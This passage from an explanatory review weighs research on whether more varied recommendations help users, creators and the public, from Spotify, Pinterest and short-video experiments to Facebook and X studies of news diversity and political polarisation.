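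Knight gives two reasons why a platform might make this mistake. It may understand how tastes develop but judge its recommendations over weeks or months, while tastes change over years. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality, without recognising that its recommendations have made some styles familiar and others stale. In the second case, the platform may never discover its mistake. If it expects little interest in hip-hop, it seldom recommends the genre, so listeners never learn to like it and the data match the platform's prediction. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The predictions can be almost perfect as long as the platform doesn't change how it recommends.

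*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. The platform with the wrong model of familiarity eventually stopped exploring. In some cases, it alternated between a good item that it had shown too often and a worse item that it showed just often enough to confirm that item's low quality. It never detected that people would enjoy the good item again after a break.

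Moderate prediction errors made the simulated users better off in the long run because they saw familiar items less often and unfamiliar ones more often. Larger errors made users worse off. Moderate errors help because they partly make up for a platform's short-term focus or mistaken beliefs, not because inaccuracy is good in itself. Knight recommends measuring results over longer periods, tracking familiarity and exploring deliberately, which could bring the same benefit with less waste.

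The model has not been tested on real listeners, and its conclusion depends on the assumed link between familiarity and enjoyment. If people know straight away whether they like a style, and never tire of it, the platform is not missing any hidden enjoyment. Even if the assumption is right, more variety at any one time may not help. Our listener would get 3 units of enjoyment from each of ten new styles if she heard them once each, but she would learn to enjoy a single style if she heard it ten times. Someone learning to like unfamiliar music may need a fairly uniform list for a while.

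Knight's main historical example is also open to doubt. Knight suggests that a modern algorithm might have stopped hip-hop from spreading in the 1970s, since listeners used to disco and funk would have shown little interest at first. But radio stations run by people also largely avoided hip-hop for years. The music grew out of parties in the Bronx, and such parties could still take place if algorithms recommended music.

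### High quality and fewer creators

Recommendations can affect creators as well as users' tastes. In *Quality-Variety Tradeoffs in Recommendation Systems on Content Platforms*, Zou, Wu and Sarvary (2025) model creators who decide whether to join a platform and how good to make their work. The platform can emphasise how well an item fits a user's tastes or its quality. Some items also unpredictably become "trendy" and attract huge interest.

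In the model, a better fit benefits both users and the platform. Emphasising quality can backfire by reducing the variety of content that creators make and the number of trendy items that emerge. Suppose each creator has a 1% chance of producing a trend. The chance of at least one trend is 87% with 200 creators, but only 39% with 50. The remaining videos might be better made, yet users could value the platform less.

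As a platform puts more emphasis on quality, the variety of what people consume first falls and then rises. The same increase in emphasis could therefore reduce variety on one platform and increase it on another, depending on where each started.

This argument would not apply to a fixed catalogue, such as a library of old films, because no creators could leave. Whether emphasising quality does harm also depends on how much users value a good match and trendy items, how much these preferences vary between users, and how easily creators can join or switch to other kinds of content. If users cared little about trends and few creators were put off, recommending the best-made items could be the right policy even if it left less variety.

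Zou and colleagues are more optimistic about fitting content to users' tastes than Yao, Liao and colleagues are in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024). That paper found that recommending purely by relevance, with little exploration, increased users' satisfaction in the short term but made the content on offer less rich in the long term. So it is not settled whether a closer match to users' tastes also helps once creators have had time to respond.

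### When engagement is the wrong target

Platforms often judge variety by its effect on engagement rather than on accuracy. Holtz and colleagues, for example, describe an "engagement-diversity tradeoff" in their results from Spotify. But if people keep watching things they would rather not watch, lower engagement may not be bad for them.

Kleinberg and colleagues model users as having an impulsive self that can keep a session going after the reflective self has had enough. In this model, the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for users in two ways. It may be more tempting to the impulsive self, or it may give less value per item but take longer to satisfy people, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide to what is best for users if nothing on the platform is very tempting and everything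 has about the same value.

In the model, mixing content can also help the user. Suppose a platform takes the earlier example's feed whose items each had a 90% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, and mixes in an equal amount from the feed with a 50% chance. The average session falls from 19 items to about 12, while the user's net gain rises from 1 unit to 7.7. The platform would see only the shorter sessions, and might conclude that users disliked the change.

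Surveys could help a platform avoid this mistake by showing whether changes that increase engagement also make people more satisfied. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people open the app. If sessions get longer while fewer people open it, the content is probably more tempting than valuable.

However, more choice can also make temptation worse. In an extension of the model, users choose from several suggested videos, any of which may tempt the impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five suggestions and 89% with ten. Variety helps in the model by Peng and colleagues for the same reason, since a list that covers more moods is more likely to contain a film the viewer will be glad to have watched. But if cravings also depend on mood, that list is also more likely to contain a film that keeps her up too late.

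The argument about inconsistent preferences is therefore a reason to distrust engagement, but not a general reason to add variety. In the two-feed example, users were better off with the mixture than with the more tempting feed, but would have been better off still with only the less tempting content.

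## Are users better off with more varied recommendations?

A platform can easily measure whether people click more when recommendations are more varied, but it is harder to tell whether they are better off. Some researchers have asked users how satisfied they are, and others have checked whether people with varied tastes stay with a service for longer. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from experiments that changed how varied the recommendations were for randomly chosen users. But these experiments mostly measured engagement, which can rise even when users become worse off.

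### Readers who liked less accurate lists

In an influential early test in 2005, *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues re-ranked lists of books to cover more topics and introduced intra-list similarity to measure the change. The varied lists were less accurate on a set of 361,349 ratings, but readers in an online study of more than 2,100 people were more satisfied with them, especially when the original lists came from item-based collaborative filtering, a common method. Satisfaction peaked at a certain degree of variety, according to the primer *Recommender Systems*.

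The gap may exist partly because accuracy measures count each good recommendation separately, as with the list of four comedies, while readers judge the whole list. But the study can't show whether readers enjoyed the books. They may approve of a list that includes a history of Byzantium but read only the thrillers.

Later research suggests that the kind of variety a system adds also matters. *Recommender Systems* describes a 2014 study by Ekstrand and others in which people were more satisfied with diverse lists of films, but less satisfied when too many of the films were unfamiliar. In a large 2019 survey of online shoppers, serendipity mattered more than diversity or novelty alone. Adding variety by recommending obscure items may therefore cancel out the satisfaction that users gain from diversity.

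### Why varied listeners stay

Satisfied users should be more likely to return, so researchers have also looked at retention. Anderson and colleagues applied their generalist-specialist score to the listening histories of more than 100 million Spotify users. They followed up a year later on people who had used the service in July 2018, comparing only those who had played similar numbers of songs. The table gives the results in percentage points above or below the average for all users.

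| Outcome after a year | Specialists | Generalists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the service (least active subscribers) | +30 | +5 | 25 |
| Left the service (highly active subscribers) | +3 | −7 | 10 |
| Started paying (most active free users) | +3 | +38 | 35 |

These gaps are very large, but they don't show that Spotify could keep specialists by playing them more varied music. Anderson and colleagues point out that varied listening and staying on the service could both be signs of an engaged music lover. Suppose 100 music lovers and 100 people who want background noise each play the same number of songs. Eighty of the music lovers and 20 of the others have varied tastes. Whether their tastes are varied or narrow, 10% of the music lovers and 40% of the others leave. Then 16 of the 100 people with varied tastes leave, compared with 34 of the 100 with narrow tastes, an 18-point gap even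 though variety has no effect on anybody.

People whose listening became more varied over the year had also moved away from Spotify's recommendations and towards their own libraries and playlists. If the benefit comes from searching for music oneself, more varied recommendations may not provide it.

Anderson and colleagues also ran an experiment to test who responds to relevance. For one week, they changed how Spotify ranked the songs in seven playlists, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, for 540,000 people on the free service. Some people heard the most popular songs and others heard those closest to the centre of their own taste. Ranking by taste raised the number of songs played by 25.7% among specialists but only 10.0% among generalists. It also raised skips, by 2.9% among specialists and 4.7% among generalists.

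The ranking method may explain part of this difference. If somebody likes funk and Gregorian chant, the centre of their taste lies halfway between the two, and the songs nearest to it may resemble neither, whereas a specialist's centre is close to songs they play. The result is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but the experiment did not vary the amount of variety, so it does not show whether variety keeps people on the service. Anderson and colleagues note that this would be hard to test, since diverse listening can mean anything from a well-curated selection to a random one.

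### More varied videos on a music service

In *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023) changed how varied the recommendations were. Working with a large music-streaming service that also recommends videos, they randomly gave users either the standard recommendations or ones from a version of the algorithm that chose more diverse content. (Chen (2026) now lists the paper as *The Impact of a More Diversified Recommender System on Digital Platforms*. These are not the researchers of the same name who developed the faster DPP.)

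On average, people who received the more varied recommendations did not watch a more varied mix of videos. They also clicked on something on slightly fewer days.

Active users, who account for most of the service's use, responded differently. For every 1% increase in the diversity of their recommendations, the diversity of what they consumed rose by 0.55%, while their total consumption did not change. Chen and colleagues found that this greater diversity was associated with more accurate predictions of what these users liked.

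That makes sense if a system needs a lot of data about someone before it can pick unfamiliar items they will like. A viewer with thousands of recorded clicks may have watched two videos about pottery, which is some evidence that they would like a third. For a viewer with five clicks, a more varied list is closer to a random one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the platform should save its more diverse recommendations for active users.

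Still, the finding is about what active users watched, not how they felt. Their viewing became broader and they watched as much as before, which is evidence that they tolerated the variety. It would be evidence that they were better off only if broader viewing is good for them in itself.

### A feed with fewer small creators

In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed a test that reduced the number of obscure videos available for recommendation. From December 2 to 12, 2022, an Asian short-video platform removed a random half of the videos by small creators from those it could recommend to 4.5 million viewers, and made no change for another 9.1 million. Small creators were those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of all creators on the platform.

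Viewers with fewer small creators in their feeds spent 0.33% more time watching. The effect on watching time was less positive for the platform's most active viewers, who are fewer than one in twenty but account for almost half of all views. Hu and colleagues conclude that showing these viewers fewer small creators reduced their watching time. Their estimates imply a drop of about 0.1%, which could be due to chance given the margins of error. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the most active viewers and everyone else than for a drop among the most active.

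The researchers suggest that active viewers care more about variety. They found that the number of categories active viewers watched fell, while other viewers' did not, but the fall was only about 0.2%. Another possibility is that people who watch for hours each day run out of suitable videos by famous creators and need videos by small creators to fill the time, while casual viewers don't watch enough to run out.

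Removing half of the small creators' videos in the test made the candidates less diverse but also more appealing on average. People watched at least 90% of a video in 15.7% of views of small creators' work, compared with 36.0% for other creators. The overall gain in watching time may therefore reflect the greater appeal more than the reduced diversity.

It is also uncertain how much the removal reduced diversity. Hu and colleagues infer that small creators add variety partly because each covers a wider range of topics than a larger creator does. This measures the variety within one creator's work. A thousand small creators who each stuck to a different hobby would look narrow by this measure, although together they would add a great deal of variety to the platform.

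A longer removal could also affect how many videos people make. In a separate experiment in March 2022, the platform showed some small creators' videos far more often, and those creators then produced 5.9% more videos than others did. If losing viewers discourages creators about as much as gaining them encourages them, a permanent removal would reduce the number of videos made, which a ten-day test on viewers could not detect.

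### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save pictures of things such as clothes and hairstyles, tested a different kind of variety, in the skin tones of the people shown. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports that Pinterest's "related" suggestions favoured pictures that looked like the one a user had just clicked on. The software matched skin tone as well as the cut of a dress, so people who clicked on a light-skinned model mostly saw more light-skinned models. One 17-year-old user complained that she had to type the word "black" to see people of colour.

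The company used a determinantal point process to balance four ranges of skin tone in fashion suggestions. The experiment ran for a month in spring 2023 in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers analysed 638,683 users, about half of whom received the new suggestions. The first twenty suggestions included all four ranges three times as often as before. Pictures of people with deeper skin tones got about 33% more views, though lighter tones still made up over 70% of what people saw.

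People who received the balanced suggestions saved about 15% more pictures with deeper skin tones. Their total saves rose by an estimated 0.5%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 4%. The researchers say that balance did not compromise engagement, which is a little too strong, since the results don't rule out a 3% fall and platforms would consider that serious. A later experiment with 838,304 users balanced body types as well as skin tones. Total saves rose by 0.1%, with a narrower margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way.

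More saves could simply follow from more views. Views of the deeper tones rose faster than saves did, so if people saw about the same number of pictures overall, saves per view fell by roughly 14%. The researchers report that the save rate rose when calculated separately for each set of suggestions. Both results can be true because the two calculations weight heavy Pinterest users differently, but the disagreement makes the save rate weak evidence that people preferred the new pictures. More reassuringly, users did not hide suggestions more often, although they could do so with one click.

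The clearest benefit was for people whose tastes the old system had served badly. These users had been in the top fifth, over the previous three months, both for the variety of skin tones they had seen and for how often they saved pictures with deeper tones. They saved about 11% more pictures in total. A typical set of twenty suggestions gave them four pictures with deeper tones under the old system and six under the new one. For everyone else, the number of pictures with lighter skin fell from sixteen to fourteen, and total saves fell by too little to distinguish from chance.

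For the first group, the more varied list was also more relevant, so they didn't have to accept items they liked less in exchange for variety. This is probably why the gain was so large. The result also shows that an average near zero can hide a real improvement for a minority.

The researchers believe the benefits lasted, because people were still saving a more varied mix nine months after Pinterest introduced the change for everyone. By then there was no control group, so a change in fashion or in the pictures available could have had the same effect. Saves also don't measure every benefit. The 17-year-old wrote that the app made her feel that people who looked like her were "not the norm", and seeing them might make her feel better even if she saved no pictures.

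### Small gains in retention

Two other companies have reported that people watched more widely and came back slightly more often. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a change to Kuaishou's recommender meant to recover interests hidden by biased training data. In a long-running test on 10% of traffic, diversity rose and the number of daily users grew by 0.069%, or about seven more for every 10,000. Watching time stayed level or rose. The gain is tiny, but the engineers say that most changes to a mature system leave retention unchanged or reduce it.

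*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a test on YouTube that diversified recommendations by what viewers might have come for, such as a particular creator, instead of by how different the videos were. Viewing of creators new to the user rose by 0.56%, and repeated viewing of those creators rose by 0.30%. Repeated viewing is a better sign of benefit to users than a first click, because someone who returns to a new creator has already seen what the creator makes.

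Neither result can be credited to variety alone. Both systems tried to better predict what each person wanted, and the greater variety may have been a by-product. The same problem applies to the Netflix updates, which raised engagement as they spread out viewing, and to the Spotify podcast experiment, in which engagement rose as variety among listeners fell. Better matching can raise engagement whether it broadens or narrows what a person consumes.

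### Two small studies in which variety lost

In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) built a federated film recommender, which trains on each person's own device and shares changes to the model but not the viewing history. For 53 days, 22 participants could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a list of 60% films from diverse genres and 40% personalised ones. They clicked on 65.4% of the recommendations in the ordinary mode and 62.1% in the diverse one.

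Slokom and Bellogin have too little data to support their conclusion that users prefer personalisation. Even if the 1,867 recommendations they recorded were divided evenly between the modes, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in seven, and the evidence is weaker still because so many of the clicks came from the same few people. Participants also decided when to use each mode, so some might have switched to the diverse list only when nothing in the ordinary one appealed and they were already hard to please. The click rate fell notably little when most of the list came from a deliberate mixture of genres.

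Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, used a stronger design, though with only 30 students. Every student started with a feed of short videos drawn evenly from five categories. When a student opened a video, a list of suggestions appeared beside it. For two days, this list contained only videos from that video's category, and for two days it drew evenly on all five. Half the students got the single-category list first, and the rest got the varied list first.

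| | Similar list | Varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 44.8 seconds | 34.0 seconds |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |
| Watching time per session | 1,078.5 seconds | 700.2 seconds |
| Next step: another suggested video | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Next step: back to the feed | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Next step: leaving the site | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The students spent much more time watching the similar videos, mainly because they stayed longer with each one. This suggests they found those videos more interesting, at least in the moment. When shown the varied list, they rarely left; more often, they went back to the feed and picked something else.

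But the varied list in this study was crude because it ignored the student's tastes. About four-fifths of the suggestions beside a cooking video had nothing to do with cooking, and there was no particular reason to expect that student to like them. A system that used MMR or calibration would take the student's tastes into account when varying the list. Participants also had to use the site for at least 20 minutes a day, so the study can't show whether variety would have made them more or less likely to open it.

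### Do fewer clicks mean lower welfare?

The simplest explanation for a fall in clicks or watching time is that people liked the recommendations less. The claim that users are better off anyway needs a reason. One possible reason is temptation, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where people keep watching after they would rather have stopped. In Kim and Lee's study, the logs would look the same whether a student who watched one cooking video after another for 18 minutes was learning to make dumplings or putting off an essay.

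The sleep reminders on a Chinese video app show why it is hard to tell whether users are better off. Luo and colleagues found that the campaign raised late-night use, and also raised overall use by 2.18% during the week it ran. If it helped the system discover videos that people wanted to watch, that is normally a benefit, but less clearly so when they are watching at three in the morning. Judged by total use alone, the campaign would count as a success.

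People could also be tempted into eagerly watching a run of similar videos that harms them, such as the runs of dieting videos that TikTok tries to avoid, according to Bengani and colleagues. If variety led people caught in such a run to watch less, that would be a point in favour of variety. This argument is much less convincing for Slokom and Bellogin's film lists, because choosing a film for the evening leaves less room for compulsive scrolling.

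Platforms can learn more about what satisfies users by asking them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that learns from occasional questionnaires as well as from users' behaviour. In a seven-day test on a short-video platform, users reported greater satisfaction, watched for longer and scored higher on a measure of retention. Satisfaction and engagement can therefore rise together, although the test did not deliberately change variety. Answers given just after a video may also not reflect regret that users feel the next morning.

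None of the experiments on variety described here compared users' regret, or their well-being over months. Chen and colleagues' experiment was well suited to this because it changed how varied the recommendations were for randomly chosen people. A questionnaire sent to both groups could have shown whether active users were glad their viewing had broadened, and whether those who clicked on fewer days missed anything.

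### Who benefits, and when

A single level of variety is unlikely to be best for everyone. Active users responded better to variety on the music service, and probably on the Asian video platform too. On Pinterest, the people who benefited had a taste that the system had neglected. More variety may do little for a new user on whom the system has little data, or for someone with narrow interests who already gets what they want.

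A service could use each person's history to estimate how much variety they like, since people's habits are fairly stable. On Spotify, the correlation between subscribers' diversity scores in one month and the next was 0.72, and after a year it was still 0.56. Listeners over 45 tended to choose a narrower range of music for themselves than those aged 18 to 24, but heard a wider range from Spotify's recommendations. Anderson and colleagues found no meaningful difference between men and women.

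But the variety in someone's past choices is an imperfect guide to what they would enjoy. Their habits may be narrow because the recommender never offered anything else, as the Pinterest experiment suggests. Slokom and Bellogin therefore favour letting users turn on variety themselves. Participants in their study changed settings 248 times, so at least some people will use such controls, though volunteers for a study of user control are probably keener to use them than most people.

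The need for variety also changes with what a person is doing. Variety could ease or worsen choice overload, the difficulty or dissatisfaction people may feel when they face too many options. A shopper looking at ten nearly identical washing machines may struggle to find a reason to pick one, and fewer, more distinct machines would help. Someone comparing a documentary, a comedy and a war film can easily tell them apart, but first has to decide what kind of film to watch. If they have already decided, most of that variety makes choosing harder.

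A list can be more varied without being longer. Pinterest rebalanced the first twenty suggestions without making the list longer, so its experiment can't show how people respond to having more to choose from. Clicks are also a poor measure of choice overload, because someone who opens eight descriptions and gives up looks more engaged than someone who finds a film straight away.

Coherence matters most after someone has made a choice. A person who puts on a playlist for a dinner party has already decided what kind of music they want, and the listeners in Lee's small study generally preferred similar songs. Kim and Lee's results fit this pattern, because their students always started from a varied feed and saw the similar list only after picking a video. Their study is therefore better evidence for recommending similar items after a choice than for a home page that offers only one kind of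 thing.

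## Does showing people more varied news and opinion benefit the public?

A more varied feed might benefit the public even if users don't enjoy it more. The usual argument is that if a recommender shows people a wider range of news and opinion, they will read more widely. They will then know more about public affairs, tolerate people they disagree with and feel less hostile towards them. If enough people change in this way, the argument goes, self-government will become easier.

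Any step between changing people's feeds and benefiting the public can fail, and effects tend to shrink along the way. If a platform adds 100 stories from the other side of politics to someone's feed, she might notice 40, open three, and read one that leaves her thinking slightly better of people who vote differently. Most of the experiments took place in the United States, so "the other side" usually means the other of two parties.

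### From the feed to what people read

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, examined each step in the chain in turn on Facebook. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American adults and randomly assigned them to be offered subscriptions to four liberal news outlets (such as MSNBC), four conservative ones (such as Fox News), or none. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

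The algorithm showed people substantially fewer posts from the outlets they had newly subscribed to if those outlets were on the opposing political side. Even so, the subscriptions changed what people read. Levy recorded the browsing of 1,835 participants and compared the slant of the news sites they visited over the next two weeks. The difference in slant between the group offered liberal outlets and the group offered conservative ones was 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives.

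A platform can also add variety by showing people less of what they already agree with. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested this on 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). For a random half of participants, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning.

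| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposing | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

More than half of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. People also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to engage with each opposing one.

The change was smaller than it seems from these percentages, because only 7% of what the typical American user sees on Facebook is political. Posts from opposing sources rose from about 55 a day to about 71. If 7% of those extra 16 posts were political, each participant saw about one more political post a day from the other side.

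Within minutes, video recommendations can influence what people choose to watch. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two from each side, and others got slanted ones, with three of the four agreeing with the video they had just seen.

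With slanted recommendations, liberal videos made up 6 percentage points more of liberals' choices and 12 points less of conservatives' choices. Participants in every group still picked their own side more often than they would have at random. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Haroon and others on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

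So a platform can broaden what people read and watch, although its own ranking and its users' preferences both push the other way.

### Does wider reading make people better informed?

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Their browser extension intercepted posts before they reached the screen, so they did not need the platforms' permission. They compared the platforms' own feeds with five alternatives, some of which favoured posts with appeal across the political divide.

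One of the five was designed to make people better informed. It added news to the feeds of 1,444 participants, up to 15% of each feed, drawn from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings and matched to each person's topics. It had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news.

Participants may have scrolled past the added stories, or already heard the main news of a presidential election elsewhere. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants might therefore have learned more if they had seen more of the added stories, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

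*Media Diversity Policies for the Public* analysed five rounds of interviews with Americans during the 2008 presidential campaign. People who consumed a lot of both liberal and conservative opinion knew more about politics but took less part in it. The survey can't show that this mix of opinion caused either difference, since people who know a lot about politics may be more inclined to seek out both sides. If it did cause both, two goals of a varied feed, informing people and encouraging them to take part, would conflict. A voter who sees merit in both candidates might understand the election better but be less willing to knock on doors for either. An editor who favoured the participatory theory of democracy would count the lower participation as a loss.

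### Hostility and tolerance

Researchers often measure political hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. It differs from policy disagreement, because two neighbours can disagree about guns and taxes and still like each other.

| Experiment | Feed tested | Compared with | Effect on hostility |
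|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Outlets from the other side | Outlets from one's own side | −0.03 |
| Stray and colleagues | Added news from varied outlets | Usual feed | −0.04 |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Usual feed | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted videos | Balanced videos | No consistent effect |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers usually differ from the average. An effect of 0.03 is very small. If we picked one person at random from each of Levy's two groups, the one offered the other side's news would be the less hostile about 51% of the time.

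The effect looks larger when compared with how slowly hostility has grown in the United States. Levy estimates that the thermometer gap narrowed by 0.96 degrees among people who took up the offer. Nationally, the gap widened by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey responses are counted. The subscriptions therefore reversed roughly two to five years of the increase, at least for the two months Levy measured.

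Levy mainly compares people offered the other side's news with people offered their own side's news, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of news changed people's feelings. Comparisons with the group that received no offer suggest that the other side's news reduced hostility, but those comparisons are less reliable because people in that group were more likely to complete the final survey.

The added news in the experiment by Stray and colleagues is weaker evidence for variety itself, because it changed the quality and quantity of people's news as well as its range. Some results could also be due to chance, since the researchers examined five feeds and ten main outcomes, and about one test in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect. However, all five feeds moved hostility in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Levy found.

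A feed can apparently make people slightly less hostile while making their time online slightly less pleasant. Participants who received the added news reported worse experiences on social media, by 0.068 standard deviations. So did people whose political posts were replaced with ones that broke stereotypes, such as posts by liberals agreeing with conservative positions. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

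Nyhan and colleagues found no effect in an experiment that was larger and more closely controlled than Levy's. They looked at eight outcomes, including hostility, extreme views and belief in false claims, and could confidently rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. For hostility, they calculate that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 in their sample, which is smaller than the one Levy found. The most likely explanation is that they tested something different. Levy offered people newspapers and broadcasters from the other side, while Nyhan and colleagues mostly replaced like-minded friends and pages with sources that had no clear leaning, which does not in itself expose people to opposing arguments.

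Less hostility does not guarantee more tolerance. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) tested tolerance separately in *It ain't easy*. They gave 715 people news selections that differed in how emotive the language was and how many alternative voices they included, two of the qualities that the RADio measures describe. The selections had at best very small effects on support for policies, tolerance of other groups and of political outcomes, and willingness to take part in politics. Extremely diverse selections may have made readers less satisfied.

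This result rules out a large change from one varied selection of news, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect like Levy's. The experiment had three levels of alternative voices, so about 240 people would have seen each. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.03 standard deviations about three times in four.

### Can opposing views backfire?

People who meet an opposing argument may think of reasons to reject it and become more certain of their original view. Researchers call this a backfire or boomerang effect. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for it.

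In October 2017, researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Everyone answered the same ten questions about policy before and after.

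Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than other Republicans. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with attention, reaching 0.60 points among those who could answer every question about the account's messages. Their method attributes the whole group's 0.12-point change to the people who complied, which is roughly the same as dividing 0.12 by their share of the group. About 38% of the Republicans who got the offer answered some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 ÷ 0.38 is close to the paper's estimate of 0.31 for those people. A stricter definition of compliance means dividing by a smaller share, so the estimate rises even if attention makes no difference. The larger estimates are therefore not separate evidence that more exposure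 does more harm, and the evidence for backfire is the 0.12-point change in an experiment with 542 Republicans.

The finding doesn't directly contradict Levy's. Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy, on which Levy found no effect, while the reduction Levy found was in hostility. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets, while Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. A senator's attack on the other party may provoke that party's supporters in a way that a newspaper report does not. Levy's participants also knew which outlets they would get, chose whether to subscribe, and were not paid to do so.

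Later research gives little reason to expect that showing people opposing views will generally backfire. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few boomerang effects, even with strongly slanted news. The Facebook users who saw more from opposing sources in 2020 did not become measurably more extreme. A platform that wants to add opposing views still has reason to start with reporters from the other side and leave out that side's most combative politicians. Bail and colleagues suggest that messages from people outside the political elite might work better.

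### Turning a ranked feed on and off

In another part of the 2020 research on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and others replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes and hostility did not detectably change. Many readers took this as evidence that ranking has little political effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that turning on a ranked feed can change people's political views even if turning it off has no significant effect. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed. As on Facebook, turning it off had no significant effect on their political attitudes. But turning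 it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. Neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

The difference may come from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them, so those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, people who had been moved to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Someone who turns the ranking off after several years still follows the accounts they found through it.

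Another possibility is that the two groups of users differ. The ranked feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch, and they might respond differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment shows that a ranked feed can change opinions within weeks, but not that a lack of variety caused the change. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw on the ranked feed and 5.4% on the chronological feed, but Democrats' views hardly changed. For Republicans and independents, the share was only slightly higher on the ranked feed (54.2%, against 52.4%), yet they seem to account for most of the shift in opinion. The sample is too small to be sure which group accounts for the shift.

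The ranked feed changed the mix of sources much more than it changed the political balance. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. A diversity measure that counted only liberal and conservative posts would miss the change in sources, and for Democrats it would show an increase in diversity.

### What short experiments can miss

Supporters of more varied feeds can reply that no experiment of this kind could detect the benefits they have in mind. A few weeks may be too short to undo years of habit, and changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change the society around them.

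The argument about time applies most strongly to the shortest experiments. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues watched videos for an average of 23 minutes. That is much longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in a decade of persuasion research from one leading journal, but far shorter than years of using YouTube. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

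This objection is weaker against experiments that lasted for months. Stray and colleagues note that, in the industry's experience, people adjust to a new algorithm in about three months, and argue that their experiment ran long enough to measure the effect after people had adjusted. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

Nobody knows whether small effects accumulate. Suppose a varied feed lowers hostility by 0.03 standard deviations a month. If none of this fades, hostility falls by 1.8 standard deviations over five years, which is large enough to change politics. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the total reduction never exceeds 0.06. A single survey after the first month would give the same result in both cases.

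The argument about society as a whole is harder to answer. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the 2020 test of chronological feeds could not measure how ranking changes what people post. If a new feed led politicians to insult each other less, both groups in an ordinary experiment would see the calmer politicians, so the experiment would find no difference between them. In practice, politicians would have no reason to change their behaviour for a few thousand users. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than their experiment did, partly because less polarised people share less polarising posts.

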